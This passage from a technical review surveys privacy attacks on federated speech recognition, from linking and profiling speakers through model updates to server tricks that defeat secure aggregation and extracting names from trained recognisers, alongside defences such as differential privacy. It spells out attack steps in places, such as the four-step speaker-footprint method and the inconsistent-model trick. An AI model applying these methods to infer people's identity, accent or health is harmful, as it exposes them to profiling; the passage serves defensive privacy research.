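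An attacker targeting such a model might recover only its internal features, as the division does for any fully connected layer deep in a network. Glytsos and McFee (2026) measured how much sound can be rebuilt from such features in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* They trained a music generator to reconstruct five-second clips from the output of each of four pretrained audio models. They then checked whether each reconstruction was closer to its own source than to any of the other 26,366 clips in the test set.

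When the features were a single list of 512 numbers for the whole clip, the true source came first 0.6% of the time, compared with about 0.004% for random guessing. A more detailed output, with 5,376 numbers for every third of a second, raised the share to 35%, and the features of EnCodec, a model trained to compress and restore audio, raised it to 89%. Within the same model, features that divided time or frequency more finely always gave better reconstructions.

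Glytsos and McFee used music with the vocals removed, and they gave the generator the exact features instead of features recovered from a gradient. They cite Zeng and Rudzicz as an example of recovering audio from gradients but did not test that attack. If Glytsos and McFee's findings carry over to speech, an attacker who recovers a recogniser's frame-by-frame features would have far more information for rebuilding the audio than one who recovers a single summary of the recording. Recognisers need frame-by-frame features because they have to place each word in time.

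## Inferring identity, accent, age and illness from model updates

An attacker can train a classifier to infer from a model update who sent it, or whether that person has a foreign accent or a speech disorder. This takes much less computing than reconstructing the recording through gradient inversion. It also works on updates that combine minutes of speech and many training steps, from which nobody has convincingly reconstructed audio.

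### A footprint for each speaker

Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models*, tested whether an attacker can tell that two updates came from the same person. They trained a speech recogniser with 13.8 million weights on 200 hours of TED talks, then adapted copies of it to speakers from other talks, using about four minutes of speech per copy. In federated averaging, a client returns an adapted copy of this kind to the server. Most speakers had enough speech to make two copies from different parts of their recordings.

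The obvious approach is to compare the weights of two copies directly, and it fails. The same research group tried this in a companion study, Mdhaffar, Bonastre and colleagues (2021), *Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, and did barely better than guessing. Tomashenko and colleagues instead measured what the changed weights do to the model's behaviour. They used a fixed set of 320 recordings by 32 unrelated people, 32 minutes in all, which they called the Indicator dataset. The attack has four steps:

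1. Run the Indicator recordings through the original model and note the outputs of one hidden layer, 512 values for each frame of sound.
2. Do the same with the adapted copy, and subtract the first set of outputs from the second.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each of the 512 differences over all frames. These numbers are the speaker's footprint.
4. Measure the distance between two footprints. If it is small enough, conclude that the copies belong to the same person.

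In the one-weight model, suppose the original weight is 0.5 and the Indicator dataset is the inputs 1 and 3. One speaker's first copy has a weight of 0.65, so its outputs differ from the original's by 0.15 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The same speaker's second copy has a weight of 0.63, which gives a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Another speaker's copy has a weight of 0.45, which gives a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The first speaker's two footprints are close together, and the other speaker's is far from both.

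The score is the equal error rate (EER), the measure used in Apple's speaker verification. It is the error rate at the threshold where missed matches and false matches are equally likely. Random guessing gives 50%.

Tomashenko and colleagues reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0.86% with footprints from the first hidden layer and 20.5% with footprints from the last. They also trained a neural network to tell speakers apart by their footprints, using 1,300 adapted copies from 736 other people. The network cut the EER at the fifth layer from 7.1% to 1.9%, but did worse than the simple distance at the first layer, probably because it had overfitted to its training speakers.

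Two features of the experiment may make the attack look stronger than it is. First, the recogniser's input includes both the sound and an i-vector, a list of 100 numbers that summarises the speaker's voice. Tomashenko and colleagues suspect that this is why the first layer reveals so much, and recognisers such as Whisper have no such input. Second, a speaker's two copies of the model were probably trained on speech from the same talk, so part of the match may come from the acoustics of the room, as with the audiobooks that Dang and colleagues used.

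Even at an equal error rate (EER) of 0.86%, comparing one person's update with those of 10,000 strangers would produce about 86 false matches. The attack is therefore much more useful for checking whether an update came from a suspected person than for searching a whole country.

It also links updates without naming anyone. To identify the person behind an update, the attacker needs another update known to come from that person. Someone with a few minutes of the person's recorded speech could presumably make one by adapting the original model to that speech. Even where updates arrive anonymously, an attacker could group one person's updates over many rounds and identify them all if any one of them is traced to that person.

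Mdhaffar and colleagues found that the weights do contain the speaker's identity, which an attacker can extract by training a network. Their network computed a speaker embedding from the weights of one layer. With the ninth of 13 layers, it reached an equal error rate (EER) of 9.07%, compared with about 48% for comparing the weights directly.

Gender was easier to infer. The researchers grouped the adapted copies into two clusters by the similarity of their weights, without using labels. At the fifth layer, 96% of people belonged to the majority gender of their cluster, a measure called purity. The test set had 553 men and 212 women, so a clustering unrelated to gender would score about 72%. These models also received i-vectors, which may have helped here too.

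### Shadow models

Most attacks that infer traits need labelled examples, which the attacker can make. The attacker collects public recordings of people whose traits are known, trains copies of the shared model (called shadow models) on them as a client would, and keeps the resulting updates. A classifier trained on these updates can then predict a trait from a real client's update. The attacker needs the shared model, which every participant receives, and the client's training settings.

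In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used this approach on photographs and text. They trained a network to recognise gender from faces, and inferred from its gradients, almost without error, whether the people in a batch were black or wore sunglasses. Neither trait had any real correlation with gender in the data. They attributed this to the network learning to separate all kinds of features in its early layers, whether or not its task requires them.

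Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, applied the idea to speech. The shared model was a small network that classified utterances as neutral, happy, sad or angry. They used three collections of recordings by actors and other participants, with 10, 91 and 12 speakers. Each collection in turn served as the private data, and the attacker trained five shadow models on the other two. The attacker then guessed a client's gender from one of its updates, chosen at random.

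| Private data | Correct guesses, single gradients | Correct guesses, federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, 10 speakers | 82% to 95% | 79% to 94% |
| CREMA-D, 91 speakers | 73% to 87% | 70% to 84% |
| MSP-Improv, 12 speakers | 88% to 97% | 80% to 94% |

The ranges cover six ways of turning speech into input features. In the two small collections, the researchers split each speaker's recordings among ten simulated devices, so the high scores there are based on very few voices. The federated averaging settings were also mild, since with batches of 20 and the reported numbers of recordings, a client took only two or three training steps. However, the shadow data came from different collections, recorded by different people, which is closer to what a real attacker would have.

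Nearly all the leakage came from the first layer. The attack did as well with that layer alone as with the whole update, but scored 50% to 65% with the last layer. This fits the fact that a fully connected layer's gradient is the error signal times the layer's input. The researchers had also rescaled each speaker's features to the same mean and spread, which removes the most obvious difference between low and high voices, so the attack must have used subtler patterns.

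Dropout reportedly made this attack stronger, although it stopped Dang and colleagues' attack on speaker identity. The size of the effect is unknown because the table that should support the claim repeats the figures from the comparison of layers.

### Why more speech can make inference easier

A large batch makes individual recordings harder to reconstruct because their gradients are averaged together, but it can make a trait that all the recordings share easier to infer. Suppose a speaker's gender shifts one entry of the gradient by 1 in every recording, while everything else shifts it up or down by about 3 at random. In a single recording, the random part hides the trait. Averaging over 16 recordings leaves the trait's shift at 1 but shrinks the random part to about 0.75.

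In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that identify which of five people produced a gradient from emotional speech. The attacks improved as the batch grew, as did attacks on income records. Another attack inferred speakers' gender with an AUC of 0.90 from the gradients of batches of 16 recordings, each batch containing speakers of only one gender. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

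A phone usually holds one person's speech, so nearly all its recordings share the same speaker, accent and age. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) is generally cautious about treating attacks that infer properties of a training set as privacy threats, since those properties normally describe a group rather than an individual. It makes an exception for a phone whose data all concern its owner, because the inferred properties then describe that person.

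Combining updates from several rounds can also reveal more about a speaker. In *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022) added noise to each client's update until guesses of gender from one update were close to chance. At the weaker noise levels, the guesses became more accurate again when the attacker combined several updates from the same client.

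### Accent, age and illness

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, October 2025) tested more traits on larger, newer recognisers. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT had been trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks read by native English speakers, and Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages.

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server. Each client fine-tunes the recogniser on a single utterance and returns the new weights. The server fine-tunes its own copies on public recordings with known traits, also using one utterance per copy. It then summarises every copy by the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each tensor (a block of weights; each layer has one or more). This reduces Whisper's 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers.

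The attacker averages these lists over all shadow models with the same trait, such as those for native speakers, and separately over the rest. The attacker then classifies a client by whichever average is closer to the client's list. This simple attack uses no neural network.

Every test was a choice between two groups, so guessing gives about 50%.

| What the attacker guessed | Speakers | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
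|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native or non-native accent | 200 | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Age 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 men | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Dysarthria or none | 15 | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 24 actors | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 24 actors | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 24 actors | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Male or female | 200 | 64% | 63% | 46% |

The attack could also tell accents apart. Using 15 shadow models for each accent, it classified 20 new speakers of each of ten accents, including Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin and Turkish. It was right at least 90% of the time for every accent, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

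Inferences about accent and dysarthria are the most sensitive because they relate to ethnic origin and health, which European law specially protects. The server's operator may already know a customer's age and gender from their account, but is much less likely to know about a speech disorder.

### Why unfamiliar speech might leak more

Surprisingly, accent is easier to infer from model updates than gender. The reverse is true of raw audio, from which software can identify a speaker's sex almost without error. Al-Ali and colleagues propose that an update reflects what the model has not yet learned. Both men and women read the LibriSpeech audiobooks, so the model has already learned from both kinds of voice. The recordings include few foreign accents, so an accented speaker produces a large update in a distinctive direction.

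Gradient size could reveal an accent because speakers whom the model already understands hardly change its weights. The error signal for the correct answer is its probability minus 1. Suppose a recogniser gives the right letter a probability of 0.95 when a native speaker says it and 0.30 when someone with an unfamiliar accent does. The signals are −0.05 and −0.70, so the second speaker's gradient at the last layer is about 14 times as large.

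If this is right, the people whose speech a recogniser transcribes least accurately lose the most privacy when they help train it. They also have the most to gain from training on their own devices. *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition* (2025) describes one of several projects to adapt recognisers to such speakers, and it cites federated systems for detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from speech.

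Al-Ali and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning the shared Wav2Vec2 model on some of the missing speech. They used 137 recordings by other speakers of the ten accents, with no more than 20 per accent. When they repeated the attack, its accuracy fell from at least 90% to at most 20% for every accent.

The attack also worked on five accents that had not appeared in earlier tests. With only six shadow recordings for each accent, it correctly identified all the Japanese, Polish and Macedonian speakers, and did nearly as well on Italian and German. Defending ten accents therefore did not protect speakers with other accents.

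The first half of this test may be flawed. All the speakers read the same English sentence, both in the fine-tuning data and in the attack. The model may have learned that sentence, in which case anyone reading it would cause a small update, whatever their accent. The second half is a useful check, since speakers of the five new accents read the same sentence and remained exposed. But the check works only if the second attack was on the fine-tuned model, which the paper implies but doesn't state.

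The explanation also fits some of the results poorly. Whisper had by far the most varied training data, yet it leaked the most on dysarthria and all three emotion tests, and more than HuBERT on accent. Young and middle-aged adults presumably both record audiobooks, so neither group's speech should differ much from the training data, but the attack separated the two groups almost perfectly.

The age result deserves some suspicion. An update cannot contain more about a speaker than the recording and transcript behind it, and even with raw speech, the software that Rahman and colleagues tested on single clips barely beat guessing on age. The attack reduced each update to a few hundred numbers, yet it separated 70 men by age without a mistake. It may have picked up another difference between the groups, such as recording equipment or reading speed. Accuracy was high in every layer of Wav2Vec2,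 which would fit a crude difference like that. Al-Ali and colleagues did not test for this.

### Why gender leaked elsewhere

Mdhaffar and colleagues inferred gender from the weights with 96% purity, and it could also be inferred from the emotion recognisers most of the time. The training data for a recogniser trained on 880 TED speakers presumably included many men and women, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain which traits leak.

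Four statistics per tensor capture roughly how much each block of weights changed, but almost nothing about which weights changed. An attack using them would detect an unfamiliar accent, which causes a large change, but miss gender if it appears as a particular pattern among many small changes. Mdhaffar and colleagues compared the individual weights of a layer, where such a pattern would be visible. Each of their models had also trained on five minutes of speech instead of one sentence, so the effect of a trait shared across the speech could accumulate.

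Traits probably leak by two routes. Melis and colleagues thought that traits leak because the network represents them, while Al-Ali and colleagues thought that they leak because the network has not learned them. A detailed attack could use both routes. The 46% to 64% result for gender comes from one simple attack, so it does not show that updates hide gender.

### How far the results reach

The samples are small. The gender and accent tests each had about 50 test speakers, so a score of 64% could reflect a true accuracy of roughly 50% to 77%. The dysarthria test had 15 speakers, eight of them with the condition, and ten utterances from each, so one unusual speaker can shift the result by almost seven percentage points. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT were often indistinguishable from chance on emotion and dysarthria, though Whisper's results were stronger.

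Scripted speech also makes the attack easier. When everyone reads the same sentence, differences between updates cannot come from the words. On real phones, the words differ in every recording and would add a great deal of variation to the updates. Only the dysarthria test used different sentences, and Al-Ali and colleagues acknowledge that systematic differences in what the two groups said may have influenced the result. The emotions in the recordings were acted.

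Attacks that infer traits such as identity or accent depend less on clients training on a single utterance than attacks that reconstruct audio do. Tomashenko and colleagues used four minutes of speech per speaker, and Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues found that larger batches helped the attack. Nobody has yet tested the accent attack on clients that train on weeks of varied speech, so it is unclear whether the variety of words would hide the accent or its repetition would make it easier to detect.

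All the speech attacks here assume that the attacker sees each person's update separately, and this is their most important assumption. Melis and colleagues found that their attack on photographs weakened once the attacker saw only the sum of updates from more than about a dozen participants. Even a successful attack on a sum may show that someone in the group has a trait without showing who.

### Whether images show the same pattern

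Work on images supports part of the proposed link. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how much privacy each training picture loses when training adds the same noise for every picture. A picture with a large gradient stands out more from the noise, so its privacy guarantee is weaker (a larger epsilon). Pictures that the model still got wrong at the end of training tended to have the largest epsilons, and the correlation between epsilon and the logarithm of the loss was above 0.9.

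On a standard set of small photographs, the average epsilon was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. For a model that classified gender from faces, the average epsilon was 35.1% higher for Asian faces, the least accurately classified group, than for Indian faces, the most accurately classified. Both groups were much smaller than the white group. Low accuracy predicted weak privacy better than group size did.

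This is the same mechanism as in the accent hypothesis, where larger errors cause larger gradients and more exposure. But Yu and colleagues measured privacy guarantees for a model trained with noise, and did not try to infer traits from a client's update.

Attacks that reconstruct pictures also expose some people more than others, for reasons that may have little to do with how well those people are represented in the data. The attack in *See through Gradients* (2021) could still match about 28% of pictures to their originals after averaging the gradients of 48, and a "vulnerable population" of pictures leaked far more than the rest. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) traces such differences to how strongly the gradient reacts to a change in the picture. For example, noise of size 1 hides pixel changes of up to about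 0.1 if changing a pixel by 1 moves the gradient by 10, but hides changes of up to 2 if it moves the gradient by only 0.5. The same noise therefore protects some pictures less than others, but neither study shows that the exposed pictures are the unusual ones.

Evidence from finished models is mixed. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that membership in the training data was consistently easier to detect for people from minority groups. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), which inferred personal traits from models trained on records such as census data, also found some groups more exposed than others. But a model's accuracy for a group did not reliably predict the group's exposure, and race was one of the exceptions.

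None of this work repeats the most informative part of the accent study, which added the missing data and measured whether the leak closed. Other common remedies may hurt the same underrepresented groups. Yu and colleagues warn that giving poorly served examples more weight in training, a common way to improve accuracy for them, would widen the gap in privacy. Adding noise protects privacy but can widen the gap in accuracy. According to *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), noise reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for others. Adding data avoids both problems, but it requires recording speakers of every accent and condition, and the results for the five new accents suggest that any group left out stays exposed.

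## Secure aggregation and differential privacy for speech models

Dropout, sign-only gradients and broader pre-training each weakened one attack on speech, but none guarantees protection against other attacks. Secure aggregation and differential privacy do provide guarantees. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, but it does not limit what that sum reveals. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the sum or the finished model. If the server adds the noise, however, it sees every update first unless secure aggregation hides them, so a speech system needs both.

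### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for phones that may lose their connection at any moment. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, for every weight. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out in the total.

For example, suppose clients A, B and C change one weight by 4, 7 and 2 respectively. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 113 becomes 13 and −135 becomes 65. A and B share the mask 38, A and C share 81, and B and C share 56.

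| Client | True value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +38 +81 | 23 |
| B | 7 | −38 +56 | 25 |
| C | 2 | −81 −56 | 65 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 113, which wraps around to 13 |

The server learns that the total is 13. The 65 from C reveals nothing by itself, because the masks are random and any true value could have produced it. Real updates contain fractions, so clients first round them to whole numbers. A version for brain recordings, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), wraps around at 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Each pair of clients exchanges short public keys and computes the same masks from them, which avoids sending long lists of masks.

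If C loses its connection before sending anything, the numbers from A and B add up to 48 and still contain the masks they share with C. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives them to the others. If enough clients hand over their shares of C's key, the server can recompute the leftover masks, 81 and 56, and subtract them to get 11, the correct sum for A and B.

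A dishonest server could abuse this repair by falsely claiming that C had dropped out, collecting the shares, and unmasking the 65 that C had sent. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second mask of its own. The other clients help the server remove either C's second mask or C's paired masks, but never both.

The protocol adds little bandwidth overhead. With 1,024 clients and about a million values per client, clients sent 1.73 times as much data as they would have without protection.

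Secure aggregation hides individual clients' updates from the server, and most attacks on speech need those updates. Dang and colleagues identified speakers from the gradient of one utterance, and averaging over eight recordings sharply weakened their attack. Their recovery of transcripts and the reconstructions of spoken commands also start from one client's gradient, while the accent and dysarthria attacks in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* start from one client's weight changes. Google's wake-phrase training used 400 phones per round, so with secure aggregation the server would have seen only the sum of their updates.

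Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, but that sum can still reveal private information. Bonawitz and colleagues say the server may learn that someone in the group wrote a given word, but not who. That is enough protection for a common word, but if someone dictates a surname and an illness in the same sentence, the words may identify a person even if the server can't link them to a phone. Small groups are riskier, since Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most of the sentences behind the combined update of four language-model clients.

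### Servers that alter the model

The masks protect clients only if the server sends the correct model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) concluded that secure aggregation, as then used, added no security against a malicious server, because the server can defeat it by sending different models to different clients.

In the three-client example, the server sends A the real model. It sends B and C a version in which some units output zero for every input, so the gradient of the weights feeding those units is also zero. B and C then send masked zeros, the masks cancel as usual, and the total for those weights is A's private value, 4.

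Clients can prevent this by making sure they all have the same model. For example, each pair of clients could compute its masks from a fingerprint of the model as well as from its keys. If two clients had received different models, their masks would not cancel and the server would get a meaningless total.

A server can also send the same altered model to everyone. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, reviewed such attacks from the client's side and concluded that most are easy to block or detect. Some insert an extra layer at the front of the network, but the standard functions for loading weights either reject or ignore a layer that the client's own model lacks. Others set convolutional filters to pass the input through unchanged. Such a filter has one large value and the rest near zero, so a client can find it by comparing the largest value with the others. Another published check looks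 for a single example whose gradient dominates the batch, but it misses attacks that extract many examples at once.

In SEER, the hardest attack to detect, the attacker trains the weights together with a secret decoder instead of setting them by hand, so they look like ordinary trained weights. The decoder can extract one picture from a batch of 512. Wang and Li found that SEER depends on batch normalisation, an older way of rescaling a network's internal values, and on clients taking only one training step. They also propose a statistical check of the weights before training starts, which they say also catches SEER. They conclude that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems.

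That conclusion may hold for speech, but the evidence comes from image networks. In Gong and colleagues' attack on spoken digits, the server gives many units identical weights, which a simple check would find. However, one of the arguments is weaker for speech because the standard Conformer, a common design for speech recognisers, includes batch normalisation. Engineers often replace it for federated training.

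A larger problem is that the company running the server usually also writes the phone app. Checks in the app protect users from an intruder or rogue employee who controls the server, but a company that wanted to read its users' updates could ship an app without the checks, unless outsiders can inspect it.

### What the finished model reveals

The server uses the total to update the model, then sends the new model to every participant. Even perfect secure aggregation does not prevent that model from memorising what people said. *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) introduced noise masking, the first attack that extracts training data from a trained speech recogniser.

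They trained a Conformer on LibriSpeech audiobooks and chose sentences in which a name follows the word "mister". They replaced the sound of the name with silence or noise and ran the recording through the model, which often filled the gap. In their illustration, "mister soames was somehow" comes out as "mister havisham was somehow". The attacker needs to be able to use the model but doesn't need to see its weights. These are the results with silence:

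| Recording that the attacker alters | Model gives the correct name | Model gives any name from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentence, original recording | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| Training sentence, synthetic voice | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Unseen sentence, real recording | 0.9% | 49.1% |
| Unseen sentence, synthetic voice | 1.9% | 35.8% |

The 55.2% figure is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that has learned that names follow "mister" will often supply one, and this model did so almost as often for sentences it had never seen. The correct-name rate is better evidence, at 11.8% for training recordings against 0.9% for unseen ones.

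The attack did little better than chance when the attacker had the sentence but not the original recording. Someone who has the original recording usually knows the name already. The realistic victim is a person whose name was bleeped out of a published recording, if the uncensored version was in the training data. The names came from novels, where a character's name recurs many times, so a detail that someone mentions once on a phone may be harder to extract.

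Amid and colleagues proposed word dropout, a defence that silences one random word in each training recording and deletes it from the transcript. Combined with background noise in the training audio, it barely changed the recogniser's word error rate (WER) on clean speech, from 2.0% to 2.1%. When the attacker replaced a name with silence, the attack recovered only 0.3% of names. With other noises it still recovered 5.9%, compared with 7.9% without the defence. The model had apparently learned to output nothing for silence rather than to forget the names.

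The attack also works on models pretrained without transcripts. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) attacked a speech encoder with 600 million weights that had been pretrained on audio alone. They first trained it to transcribe, using public recordings from which they had removed sentences containing a name after a title such as "Mr". Noise masking then recovered the correct name for about 1.5% of the sentences from the encoder's original training data. With silence as the mask, about 8% of guesses were correct when they ignored outputs that left the gap empty. Training only on untranscribed audio, which is far more common on phones than transcribed audio, is therefore not a defence.

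Removing every recording with such a name before pre-training cut the success rate to 0.3% or less. Adding noise and short silences to the training audio worked equally well without raising the word error rate. Removing repeated phrases barely helped, and Jagielski and colleagues had to discard 35% of the data to remove even a few per cent of the phrases that contained names.

### Whether membership tests measure membership

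An attacker may only want to know whether a person's speech was in the training data. If a clinic trained the model on its patients' speech, confirming that a person's speech was included reveals that they were a patient. These attacks, called membership inference, mostly rely on models performing better on their training data than on other data.

*Evaluating the vulnerability of end to end automation speech recognition models* tested an attack that uses differences in a recogniser's error rates to infer whether speech was in its training data. When the recogniser was trained with strong measures against overfitting, the attack was right only 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing. But for 25.3% of speakers, more than three quarters of its positive predictions were correct. Some speakers could reach that level by chance if they had few recordings, but an average near 50% does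 not show that every speaker is safe.

High attack scores can be misleading too. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested two models that take in sound and produce text, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. On LibriSpeech, their attack on Audio Flamingo 3 distinguished training recordings from test recordings with an AUC of 0.938, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier trained only on the sound of the recordings, without using the model, reached 0.998. The two sets of recordings differ in ways unrelated to the model, so the attack may have detected those differences instead of membership.

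On two collections where the simple classifier could not tell the sets apart, the attack scored between 0.49 and 0.52. This suggests either that large models trained on huge, varied data memorise few individual recordings or that current attacks cannot detect the memorisation.

Dong and colleagues also argue that the models remember a particular voice saying particular words. When they replaced the recordings with synthetic speech of the same words, the attack's scores against the two models on European Parliament speeches fell from 0.62 and 0.68 to about 0.5. But the simple classifier had scored 0.67 on that collection, so it did contain differences in recording conditions. Synthetic speech removes those differences along with the voice, which could explain the drop just as well.

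*Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence on speech synthesisers that companies fine-tune on private recordings. Its attack gives the synthesiser a recording and its transcript, has it read the same words in the same voice, and measures how closely the output matches the original. Across three synthesisers, the attack determined whether a speaker had been in the fine-tuning data with an AUC from 0.80 to almost 1. For single recordings, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. The attack still worked when the recordings not used for fine-tuning came from the same speakers as those that were, so it was not merely distinguishing between two groups of voices.

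The two 2026 results are compatible, because fine-tuning on a small set of voices gives a model far more opportunity to memorise each one. A federated model trained on millions of users is closer to the large models that Dong and colleagues tested, while one adapted to a small group of patients is closer to the synthesisers.

### What epsilon promises

Differential privacy compares training with a person's data and training without it. The user-level version, which Pelikan and colleagues used at Apple, adds or removes all of one person's recordings. The weaker example-level version adds or removes a single recording. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set R of possible results,

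Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

where D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person. The term δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit, and Apple set it to one in a billion. An epsilon of 7.2 allows a result to be about 1,340 times as likely with a person's data as without it, and an epsilon of 4.5 about 90 times.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's speech was in the training data. After seeing the model, the attacker could be at most 93% sure if epsilon is 7.2, 48% sure if it is 4.5, and 2.7% sure if it is 1. These limits hold even for an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees every intermediate model, so real attackers usually end up much less certain.

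User-level protection covers everything a phone contributes, including the voice of a guest it recorded. The protection weakens when several people contribute the same secret. According to *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), epsilon grows in proportion to the number of people whose data change together. If four members of a household each say their home address to their own phones, an epsilon of 4.5 per person becomes 18 for the address. This allows an outcome to be about 66 million times as likely with the address in the data as without it, or the reverse.

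### Apple's recogniser with 250 million weights

Pelikan and colleagues aimed to train a large speech recogniser under user-level differential privacy. In large models, noise overwhelms the updates because its norm grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping limits each update's norm to a fixed value, C.

At the noise level that Apple needed for an epsilon of 7.2, an average over 1,024 clients has noise of about 0.0006 × C on each weight, where C is the maximum length of a client's update. Over the 250 million weights of a large speech recogniser, the noise has a total length of about 9.5 × C, at least nine times that of the update. On a model the size of Google's wake-phrase detector, with 320,000 weights, its length is only 0.34 × C. Averaging over more clients reduces the noise on a large model. With 204,800 clients per round, its length on the recogniser falls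 to about 0.05 × C.

The noise also affects some layers more than others. Pelikan and colleagues found that updates to the attention layers, which combine information from different moments of the recording, were about ten times smaller in magnitude than updates to the layers that rescale internal values. Every weight gets the same amount of noise, so the noise distorts the attention layers' updates the most.

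Their remedy was to clip each layer separately. Suppose a model has two layers of equal size, with updates of length 10 and 1, and the clipping limit C is 1. Clipping the whole update shrinks both layers' updates by the same factor, to about 0.995 and 0.0995. Clipping each layer to 0.707 instead gives both updates that length. The total length is 1 in both cases, so the required noise is the same, but the weaker layer's signal is seven times as strong with separate clipping. The version that worked best gave larger layers higher limits.

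The server then applied the average with LAMB, an optimiser that scales each layer's step by the length of its weights relative to the length of its update, so the absolute size of the clipped updates hardly matters. When they added no noise, Pelikan and colleagues could clip updates with an average length of 0.7 to a length of 10⁻⁸ without harming the recogniser.

The starting model, trained on 100 hours of audiobooks, had a WER of 61.2% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Federated training on 34,753 Common Voice speakers, with 1,024 in each round, cut the WER to 19.1% without noise. At the lowest noise level in the table below, clipping the whole update gave a WER of 31.1%, and clipping each layer separately gave 20.4%.

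| Users needed | Phones per round | Epsilon | Allowed ratio | WER | Increase due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 204,800 | 7.2 | 1,340 | 20.4% | 1.3 points |
| 7 million | 204,800 | 4.5 | 90 | 23.7% | 4.6 points |
| 3.5 million | 102,400 | 4.5 | 90 | 26.5% | 7.4 points |
| 1.7 million | 51,200 | 6.5 | 670 | 28.2% | 9.1 points |

Nobody has run training at these sizes. The WERs come from the experiment with 34,753 speakers, where the noise behind the first row gave an epsilon of about 120 million, which provides effectively no privacy guarantee. The epsilons are calculated for larger populations, with the same noise in each averaged update. Pelikan and colleagues assume that the WER would stay the same, which is reasonable and perhaps pessimistic, since larger groups also average out differences between speakers.

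The practical demands are harder to meet. With 7 million users, each phone would take part in about 59 of the 2,006 rounds. An uncompressed update of 250 million weights is about 1 GB.

The experiment also relied on a correct transcript for every recording, which phones rarely have. *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (Bae, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2026), also from Apple, uses each phone's copy of the model to generate the transcripts. This works if the server keeps training on a small set of correctly transcribed speech between rounds. The paper leaves out differential privacy because its noise may interfere with that stabilising step. Nobody has yet combined differential privacy with model-generated transcripts, and a real system would need both.

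The clipping recipe also fails on some newer models. *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, López and Sant, 2026) combined Whisper's audio encoder with a small language model and trained add-on weights in both. The language part's updates were about 12 times as long as the audio part's. But the audio part held 73% of the trainable weights, so clipping limits based on layer size gave it most of the allowance and left too little for the language part. The WER rose to 30.5%, compared with 19.6% when the whole update was clipped at once. Giving each part a separate allowance brought the WER back down to 19.9%. On Voxtral, whose two parts had updates of similar length, separate allowances did worse than limits that adjusted during training.

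Luque and colleagues say that with their method an attacker learns 4.47 times less about the audio part, where the speaker's voice matters most. That number compares the noise with the largest update the new limit allows. After the first rounds, only 5% to 14% of the audio updates reached the limit, so it left most of them unchanged, and the noise was the same as before. Luque and colleagues did not test an attack, and they report no epsilon for their 316 simulated clients. Clients must also trust the server to add the noise.

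In Apple's scheme, each client adds its share of the noise before uploading. If the scheme were combined with secure aggregation, the server would never see a total without noise.

### Who is left out

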